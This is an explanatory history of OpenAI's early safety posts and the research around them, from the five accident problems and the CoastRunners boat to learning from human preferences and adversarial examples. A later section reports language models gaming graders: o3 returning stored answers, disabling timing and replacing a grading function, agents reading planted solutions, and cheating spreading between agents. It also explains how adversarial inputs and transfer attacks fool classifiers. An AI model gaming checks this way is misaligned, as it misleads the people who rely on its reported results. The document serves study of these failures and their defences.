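# OpenAI's early technical safety posts, 2016 to 2019

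## "Concrete AI Safety Problems" (June 2016): five research problems about accidents

In June 2016, OpenAI was a small non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, less than a year old. Between then and November 2019, it published a series of blog posts on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In these posts, researchers restated worries about AI as research problems and looked for versions they could test on existing systems. The first post, published on 21 June 2016, listed five such problems.

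Most AI systems of the period, like most today, were built with machine learning. Designers start with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function does well on examples. The result is a trained model, and nobody has to write out the rules it will follow. The formula a computer uses to calculate how well the model does is called the objective function. It might be the share of words a speech recogniser transcribes correctly, or the share of games a Go program wins.

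Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, training shifts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever brings in more total reward. The designer supplies the reward function, which calculates the reward from what happens in the environment. In the standard set-up, the agent gets no other information about what the designer wanted, which causes much of the trouble.

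### The post and the paper behind it

OpenAI's short post *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman, announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Researchers at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning group, had led the paper. Of its six authors, only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his affiliation. Christiano listed Berkeley, though according to the acknowledgements he did a small part of his work on the paper at OpenAI and as a contractor elsewhere. Dario Amodei, who led the paper with Chris Olah, was at Google Brain in June. He had moved to OpenAI by 31 August, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published Ariel Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of an interview with him.

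So the post is weak evidence of what OpenAI was researching in mid-2016, but better evidence of the kind of safety research it wanted to be part of. Christiano and Brockman wrote that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and they offered the five problems as an answer. They conceded that many of the problems were old and added that some were already in OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. They hoped the paper would draw more people into the work.

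### Accidents, sorted by where the design went wrong

The paper is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". An accident happens when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The definition excludes deliberate misuse. It also excludes harm that the designer foresaw and accepted, an exclusion critics later returned to.

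"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. Two of the five problems belong here. Negative side effects arise when the objective covers one task and leaves out everything else: a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase if that is the quicker way. Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that satisfies the reward function but defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess can collect it by switching off its camera. (OpenAI's post of December 2016 took up a real case, in a boat-racing game.)

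The designer may instead have a sound objective that takes too much effort to check, a problem called scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray mobile phones. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but as Amodei remarked in the interview, nobody would buy such a robot. It has to rely on a few answers and a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, such as the amount of visible dirt.

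The last possibility is that the objective is fine and the harm comes from learning. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. A robot trained on factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office. Amodei and colleagues worry most about systems that fail this way while remaining confident. In the interview with Conn's institute, Amodei gave two real examples. Speech recognisers did very well on clean, unaccented American speech and terribly on anything else, and Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data drawn largely from white people.

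This sorting is useful because it separates failures that more training would fix from those it would not. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A better learner would find the vase-breaking route sooner. Broader data or a better estimate of the model's own uncertainty can help with distributional shift. The paper acknowledges that the categories can overlap. For example, an easily computed proxy used in place of time-consuming oversight may omit the vase, which turns an oversight problem into a side-effect problem.

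### Why "don't break anything" is hard to write down

Side effects got the paper's most original treatment, and the analysis is a good sample of its method.

A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but no designer will list everything in an office that a robot could break, short-circuit or scratch. Damage to anything unlisted doesn't affect the score, so even a tiny advantage on the task can lead the robot to cause a large disruption. Suppose that going around an unlisted vase takes two extra seconds and the robot loses 0.01 points per second. Knocking the vase over then scores 0.02 points more than going around it, so training favors knocking it over.

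A more general remedy is to penalise change as such. Call the state of the room at the start s₀ and its state at time t sₜ, and let d measure the distance between two states. The agent would then maximise something like

task reward − λ · d(sₜ, s₀),

where λ sets how much change matters compared with the task. Amodei and colleagues call a penalty of this sort an impact regulariser, and they reject this version of it as very naive. The distance d counts every change, whoever caused it. If an office worker comes in and moves a chair, the penalty goes up, and the robot can bring it down again by putting the chair back, or by keeping the worker out. An agent trained on this formula would have an incentive to freeze the room as it was.

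The next attempt compares the actual future with the one that would have followed if the robot had done nothing. The worker moves the chair in both, so the only differences left are those due to the robot. This requires a definition of "doing nothing", which the paper writes as a null policy, π_null. The definition is easy for a robot standing in a corner, but a robot carrying a heavy box across the room may drop it if it suddenly stops acting. The authors suggest replacing inaction with a policy already known to be safe, if inefficient, and improving on it step by step, which helps where such a policy exists.

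Even with a good baseline, the designer must still choose the distance measure d, and the penalty depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan changes the room constantly if the description includes the position of each blade, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on. The mathematics doesn't determine which description captures the changes people care about.

The paper also considers penalising the agent's capacity for influence, so that the robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. One existing candidate for measuring influence is empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions can carry into the future state of the world. However, empowerment measures how precisely the agent can control the world, not how large the consequences are.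 A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. If someone writes down everything the robot does, the robot has maximal empowerment but almost no impact. Worse, a penalty on empowerment could reward smashing the vase now, because the robot could no longer affect it afterwards.

Another idea is to learn the penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. The paper acknowledges that side effects are themselves a proxy for harm to other people's interests, so there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

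None of these proposals solves the problem, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes them as preliminary. But they are more specific than a general demand for common sense, and each has a known way of failing.

### The case for treating safety as engineering

The best-known argument about AI accidents in 2016 came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and concerned machines far more capable than people. Amodei and colleagues did not dispute it, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) was blunter in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, on Google's research blog, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He also called the five problems "minor issues today", and the proposal was to start work on them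 while they were still minor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points to three trends that could make these problems grow. The first is the rise of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts on the world and learns from the results. The second is more complex agents and environments, which leave more room for side effects and for gaming a reward. The third is greater autonomy, which removes the person who might have caught an error. The paper also argues that the same few causes produce bad objectives across very different tasks, so a general remedy might carry over from one task to another. This was a response to the objection that a bad objective is simply one designer's mistake, to be fixed case by case.

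For each problem they proposed experiments that a laboratory could begin at once:

- For side effects, an agent moves a block through a toy world full of vases, laid out afresh in every round, and the test is whether it learns to spare them without any instruction to do so.
- For reward hacking, the environment contains a "delusion box", a means by which the agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning high reward.
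- For scalable oversight, the agent sees its reward in only a random 10% of rounds and should learn nearly as fast as if it saw all of them, first on simple balancing tasks and then on Atari games.
- For safe exploration, a suite of environments holds varied catastrophes with enough pattern for a careful agent to predict them. OpenAI built a benchmark in this spirit three years later.
- For distributional shift, a speech recogniser trained on a standard dataset has to report accurately how unsure it is when the speech is noisy or accented.

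This list is the strongest part of the case because each item describes a result that could come out badly. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei explained the reasoning and called his difference with researchers on long-term risk "tactical". He thought the scenarios that worried Bostrom were these same problems in a system more powerful than people, and that the way to learn about them was to guess that a system has a problem, test it, find that it has one part of the problem but not another, and try again. He hoped that work on present systems would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues", but nothing in the 2016 paper tests whether what is learned from weak systems transfers to strong ones.

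The paper was well received. In the same interview, Amodei said that even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and vocal sceptic of long-term AI risk, had told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. Holden Karnofsky (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, recommended it as a guide to how tractable the problem was and an example of the research he would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. The paper's acknowledgements thank both Karnofsky and Krakovna, and a grant from Krakovna's institute supported Christiano. Praise from people this close to the work is weak evidence of its merits, although a funder's enthusiasm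 still matters to a young field. Etzioni's approval would be stronger evidence because he was a sceptic, but we know of it through Amodei.

### Objections from two directions

While at the AI Now Institute in New York, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe looked for the paper's problems in real disasters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches each of three of the five problems with cases.

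Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as their cases for safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. According to Raji and Dobbe's account of the official investigation, Uber's managers could review operators' behavior on past trips but rarely did, and the investigators attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". The other crash was in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system but did not, and the investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes. Both cars came with a safety mechanism of a kind that AI researchers recommend, but the people involved failed to use it.

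Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general for the clinic, and it adapted poorly to new findings. A new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer after a trial with 55 patients, but only four of them had lung cancer, too few to change the system's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe link this rigidity to the project's end, but the drug dates from 2018 and the article they cite for the closure from 2017, so the example can illustrate the weakness but does not explain the closure.

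"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" concludes that AI failures rarely come from the technology alone. It recommends that researchers study engineering practice and real incidents, and ask what a system does to everyone it affects, whereas the 2016 paper asks whether the system did what its designer intended. On side effects, it adds that companies sometimes harm people knowingly, and gives the example of Netflix, which was sued over private viewing records it had released in a contest to improve its recommendations.

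The paper's stated limits answer part of this criticism. Amodei and colleagues said at the outset that they supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but were writing about another class of problem, accidents. They also said that methods against side effects could not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each deployment. The Netflix case is outside their definition of an accident, and they never claimed to cover it. Watson fits their scheme rather well, as a case of a proxy diverging from what it stood for.

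The car crashes are harder to set aside. They were accidents by the paper's own definition, even if neither car was exploring in the technical sense of trying out actions to learn from them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses having a person check an agent's risky actions, and warns that there may be too many to check or that they may come too fast to judge. It does not consider that the person may have stopped paying attention. A laboratory can measure how many questions an agent asks, but none of the five experiments would show whether a manager at a company reads the logs.

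The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked for years on the problems of systems more capable than people, released its own agenda in July 2016. It differed from "Concrete Problems" over where to begin. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), says that MIRI's older theoretical programme starts from the least understood long-term problems, while "Concrete Problems" starts from the long-term problems most applicable to present systems. MIRI later recommended "Concrete Problems" in a submission to the White House.

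The new agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), sets a stricter test. A solution must still work on systems much more capable than any that existed at the time, so a method fails if it depends on the system never discovering some fact or strategy. Taylor and colleagues argue that a system able to represent its programmers' beliefs would have an incentive to hide a flaw in its objective, because the programmers would fix the flaw if they knew about it. Amodei and colleagues had raised a similar concern, but only in passing. They suggest "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent's attempt to cheat, and warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it.

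Andrew Critch, a co-author of the MIRI agenda, and David Krueger made a sharper statement four years later in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of the field. They wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed the risk of human extinction at length, and they listed the "Concrete Problems" paper among the agendas they compared. They thought the overlap between present and future problems was good, but warned that a technique that works on today's systems and fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay about the problem as a whole, arguing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If he is right, the feedback loop Amodei relied on would be unavailable where it matters most, because it requires failures that the experimenters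 survive. If dangerous capabilities instead arrive gradually, and the early failures resemble the later ones, researchers could learn from the early failures in time. The dispute over the engineering approach depends on which of these is true, and researchers cannot settle that with experiments on cleaning robots.

### What became of the framing

The engineering view became common in academic research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, gathered up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and other large groups dealt with monitoring, unsafe exploration and adversarial attacks. Only a few papers addressed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering long practised in aviation and medicine, and they object to defining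 the field by the risk of extinction. Amodei and colleagues took a similar position in 2016, but they presented practical problems as a way into the larger ones, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want practical problems to count as AI safety in their own right.

Their method skews the result somewhat. They searched databases of published research for words such as "safe" and "robust", left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extreme risk takes place, and traced further papers from eleven influential ones, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, added work from 35 laboratories and other groups, which brought the safety collection to 1,780 papers, and compared it with 1,770 papers on AI ethics. Safety research now looked mainly concerned with risks from what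 AI systems may become able to do, while ethics research dealt more with injustice and harms already under way. The two collections overlapped on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, the last of which is close to what Raji and Dobbe had found missing from the five problems.

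## "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild" (December 2016): the boat that did not finish its race

Six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed reward hacking among its five problems, OpenAI published an example from its own work. Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Jack Clark described it in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* on 21 December 2016. An agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

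### Three targets in a lagoon

OpenAI had recently started using Universe, its software for training agents and measuring their performance, and one of the training games was CoastRunners. Most people take the game's aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets laid out along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and they included the game in an internal set of racing games used to benchmark reinforcement-learning systems.

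The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. According to Clark and Amodei, this was also more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

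Clark and Amodei do not name the learning algorithm, give the number of training runs or describe the human players. They suggest remedies but report no test of any. A controlled experiment would have changed the reward, kept everything else the same and checked whether the circling stopped. Their single demonstration shows that an ordinary agent can hack an ordinary game score, but not how often this happens or whether the agent would have found the lagoon in a second training run.

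An example with invented numbers shows why circling can outscore finishing. Suppose the course takes 120 seconds and has 30 targets worth 100 points each, so a boat that finishes scores 3,000. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every 9-second loop. In 120 seconds it completes 13 full loops, hits 39 targets and scores 3,900. Training therefore shifts the agent towards the lagoon, and further training would only improve its timing there.

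The obvious repair is a bonus for crossing the line, but it has to be large enough. A bonus of 1,000 points makes finishing worth 4,000, which beats the lagoon. But if the game runs for 300 seconds unless the boat finishes first, the lagoon yields 9,900 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 6,900. To choose the right bonus, the designer needs to know about the lagoon and how long a boat can stay there.

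### Goodhart's law and five other causes

In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues had listed six sources of reward hacking. The boat is a clear case of one of them, Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises the measure hard. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose use of bleach normally rises with the amount of cleaning it does. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. In CoastRunners, score and progress presumably rise together for people trying to win, because the targets lie along the route. The agent pursued only the score, which then stopped reflecting its progress in the race.

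Another source is what the paper calls environmental embedding. A reward has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with it. An agent playing a board game, for example, might tamper with the sensor that counts its points. Amodei and colleagues thought this form particularly hard to prevent. They worried most about cases where a person supplies the reward, since the agent would then have an incentive to coerce that person. The boat, by contrast, earned every point by hitting a target, and the counter worked correctly throughout.

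The other four sources fit the boat less well:

- An agent may see only part of what matters, so that its reward depends on appearances.
- A complicated system has more bugs to exploit. In principle, a player can run arbitrary computer code from inside the game Super Mario.
- A reward may depend on an abstract concept that a neural network has to learn, and the network may have errors for the agent to find.
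- A reward may reinforce itself. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they get more clicks, and a brief burst of popularity can become permanent.

The right defence depends on the cause. Isolating the score counter from the agent, one of the paper's suggestions, protects against tampering and would have made no difference in the lagoon. Capping the reward would have helped only a little. With a cap of 3,000 points in the invented example, the lagoon loses its advantage, but the boat still has no reason to leave, because ten loops reach the cap in 90 seconds and the course takes 120. Another of the paper's suggestions is to combine several rewards. Rewarding targets only while the boat moves forward along the course would probably have worked, but someone would have had to think of that rule in advance.

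### Three remedies, and doubts about them

Clark and Amodei proposed three research directions, in addition to designing rewards with more care.

The first is learning from demonstrations, in which the agent imitates people. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so an agent that imitates them would too. This avoids the need to write a reward function, but it requires people who can perform the task, and an agent that only copies them has no obvious way to surpass them.

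Another is transfer learning, which uses what a system learned on some tasks to help with a new one. An agent trained on many racing games might infer a "common sense" reward that values finishing the race, because finishing usually matters in such games. Clark and Amodei were most doubtful about this approach. If driving off the road carries only a small penalty in the training games, the agent may treat it as equally unimportant in a new setting where the stakes are much higher. They also warned that a neural network used to infer rewards could assign high values to situations that match no sensible goal, a weakness related to the adversarial examples that OpenAI wrote about from 2017.

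The remaining proposal was human feedback, in which people would judge how well the agent had done or even share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. OpenAI tested the general idea within six months.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

In June 2017, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray presented the method in OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences*. They had developed it with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the full account.

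The agent begins by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network called the reward predictor then learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. As the agent improves, the person compares clips of its newer behaviour, and the predictor learns from those choices too.

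The connection between choices and rewards is a simple formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and totals of 2 and 1 give about 73 percent. Training adjusts the predictor to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes answer even easy comparisons carelessly. They trained several predictors and asked people mainly about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

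The agents never saw the real reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. Agents learned a good deal on most of the games, but on Qbert the agent failed to get past the first level. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took them two hours and produced a clumsier flip.

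The result closest to the boat example came from Enduro, an Atari driving game in which players score by passing other cars. An agent that starts with random moves rarely passes anyone, so it learns little from the score. The human judges favoured any progress towards passing, whereas the CoastRunners score did not reward progress along the course. The agent trained on the judges' choices did better than one trained with a standard algorithm on Enduro's score.

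Reward hacking still occurred. When the researchers collected all the human feedback at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of the goal, and the agent had optimised that part, much as the boat had. Collecting feedback throughout training fixed this. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth.

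These results are good evidence that people can convey a goal with little effort and without writing it down. They are weaker evidence of how the methods compare, because each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers acted as judges for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflip. CoastRunners was not among the tasks, so this work did not show that feedback would have got the boat out of the lagoon.

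### How others retold and generalised the case

The boat became a standard example, and some details changed in the retelling. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) included it among about 60 cases of agents that satisfied the literal objective but not its purpose. In their account, the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting targets, which is a small reward added along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. In Clark and Amodei's description, however, the points were the game's own score.

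The two versions point to different mistakes. If the targets were a shaping reward, the designers had the right goal but added a flawed reward to guide the agent towards it. A known safeguard, which Krakovna and colleagues mention in passing, is to make the shaping "potential-based". Every position is given a value, and the agent is rewarded only for the change in value as it moves. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing overall, because its gains and losses around the loop cancel out. In OpenAI's version, there was no separate reward for finishing, so the safeguard would not have helped.

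As with the vase in the 2016 paper, a better learning algorithm can make things worse. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the loophole is a good sign for someone testing algorithms, because the agent did find more reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can do better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward. They proved that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, every proxy is hackable apart from two uninteresting kinds. These are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and proxies that give all policies the same value and so teach the agent nothing.

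Their cleaning example helps to explain why. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the proxy is safe, because any plan that scores higher on the proxy is at least as good for the owner. This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. A plan that cleans the attic 1 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.01 on both. The proxy gives cleaning only the kitchen the same score as doing nothing, so even a small chance of cleaning the attic makes it rank the worse plan higher.

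This result shows that hacking is possible, but Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy does not guarantee it. They cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because the robot could do more good by solving climate change, even though it is very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes a definition based on correlation, which is closer to the Goodhart account of the boat. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect proxy. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies, limiting how hard the system optimises, or using methods that do not rely on maximising a reward alone. These methods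 include constrained reinforcement learning, which sets separate limits on harmful behaviour. OpenAI took it up in 2019.

### Reward hacking in language models

The boat had no way to find out what its designers wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explicitly contrasts the boat in this respect with recent language models. METR had been testing language models, including OpenAI's o3, on programming and AI research tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer already stored by the grading software, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times.

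METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one research task. In another case, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always returned a perfect score. This is much closer to the tampering Amodei and colleagues had feared than to what the boat did. METR notes that the models received no reward during these tests, so the cheating is evidence of habits learned in training.

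Telling a model not to cheat helps, but how much it helps depends on what the designer already knows. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed a folder with the solution and the grading tests inside each of 89 programming tasks and automatically recorded whether the agent opened the files. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened them.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
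|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates the dishonesty. A note in the folder explained what the files were but did not forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it. The middle column is more worrying, because designers can give only a general warning about a loophole nobody has noticed, as was the case for OpenAI's researchers with the lagoon. Roth and colleagues say the true rates could be higher, since they could detect only the shortcuts they had planted.

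Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. In the first round, when there was no earlier work to copy, 33 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in 2025 that a fall in obvious cheating would need careful checking, because punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

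## The posts on adversarial examples (2017 to 2019)

The boat-racing agent failed because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. A model can also fail when its designers have the right goal and good test results, if someone searches for inputs that break it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four co-authors, was published on 24 February 2017 and compared such inputs to optical illusions for machines. It explained how adversarial examples work, why the known defences were weak, and why a laboratory concerned with AI safety should care about them.

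### Why tiny changes are enough

At Google, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. Each change raises the output by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they raise it by 1. In general, moving each of n inputs by ε in this way shifts the output by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights.

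The direction of each change matters a lot, because moving every input up or down by 0.01 at random would produce effects that mostly cancel, and the output would typically move by only about 0.03. The number of inputs also matters, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. To find the worst direction, an attacker uses the gradient, a list that gives, for each input, how fast the output changes as that input changes. In a linear model the gradient is just the list of weights. In a neural network it differs from picture to picture, but a computer can calculate it quickly. The altered picture is then

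x + ε · sign(gradient of the error),

where x is the original picture and "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down.

In the best-known demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When each pixel value was changed by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record, the classifier labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

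The linear account explains why adversarial images take so little computation to find, but it may not be the whole explanation. In the opinion paper *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field had struggled to fully understand why the weakness exists.

### Photographs and game-playing agents

The panda experiment assumed that the attacker could feed a file directly to the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed original and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and gave the photographs to a classifier. With one simple method of alteration, the classifier recognised 79.8% of the photographed originals but only 36.4% of the photographed altered pictures. It had recognised 36.3% of the altered pictures before printing, so printing and photographing them removed almost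 none of the alteration's effect.

Subtler alterations more often stopped working when the images were photographed. With one method, the classifier correctly identified only 1% of the altered files but 60% of the photographs of them. OpenAI's post mentioned the successful example, in which a photographed washer was classified as a "safe". It called the approach "quite robust", which was true of the coarser alterations.

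The post also drew on new work with reinforcement-learning agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three standard algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). In their threat model, an attacker could slightly alter what a fully trained agent saw but could not interfere with its training or the game itself.

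On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and those trained with DQN tended to be the most vulnerable. In Pong, the agent moved the wrong way and missed the ball. The attacker did not need access to the agent under attack, because alterations designed for one agent harmed others that had learned the same game, though less severely. In most games, this was true even when the other agent had learned with a different algorithm.

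These effects are large, but the smallest changes would be hard to make in practice. An ordinary image file records brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would erase a change of 0.001. An attacker would have to change the numbers inside the system after it had processed the screen image. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car in the same way, but they did not test this.

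### Two defences, and a way of hiding errors

OpenAI thought that only two methods had so far given significant protection.

Adversarial training is a brute-force defense in which developers generate many adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. In 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained model mislabeled an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

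In defensive distillation, developers train one model in the usual way, then train a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of a single correct label. For a smudged digit, the second model might learn "90% seven, 10% one". The aim is to make the second model's output change more smoothly as its input changes, so that an attacker can find fewer small changes that alter the output sharply.

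OpenAI was generous in listing distillation as a defence. Six months earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* that distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but that their new attacks succeeded every time, with or without distillation. OpenAI did concede that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both defences.

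The most useful part of the post explains why a defence called gradient masking fails. Suppose a model's output for a picture is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A slight change to the picture changes these numbers slightly, and an attacker can use the gradient to find the changes that favour "cat". If the model instead outputs only its top choice, "airplane", slight changes no longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero. The model still makes every mistake it made before, but the attacker can no longer use its gradient to find them.

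Attackers can also get around gradient masking by making adversarial examples for a substitute model whose gradient is visible, since these often fool other models trained on the same task. OpenAI reported that adversarial training and distillation both accidentally masked gradients, so examples made for another model often succeeded where a direct attack failed. There was a hint of this in the 2014 figures. Examples made for the undefended model caused errors 19.6% of the time on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples made specifically for it, even though an attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who uses examples made for another.

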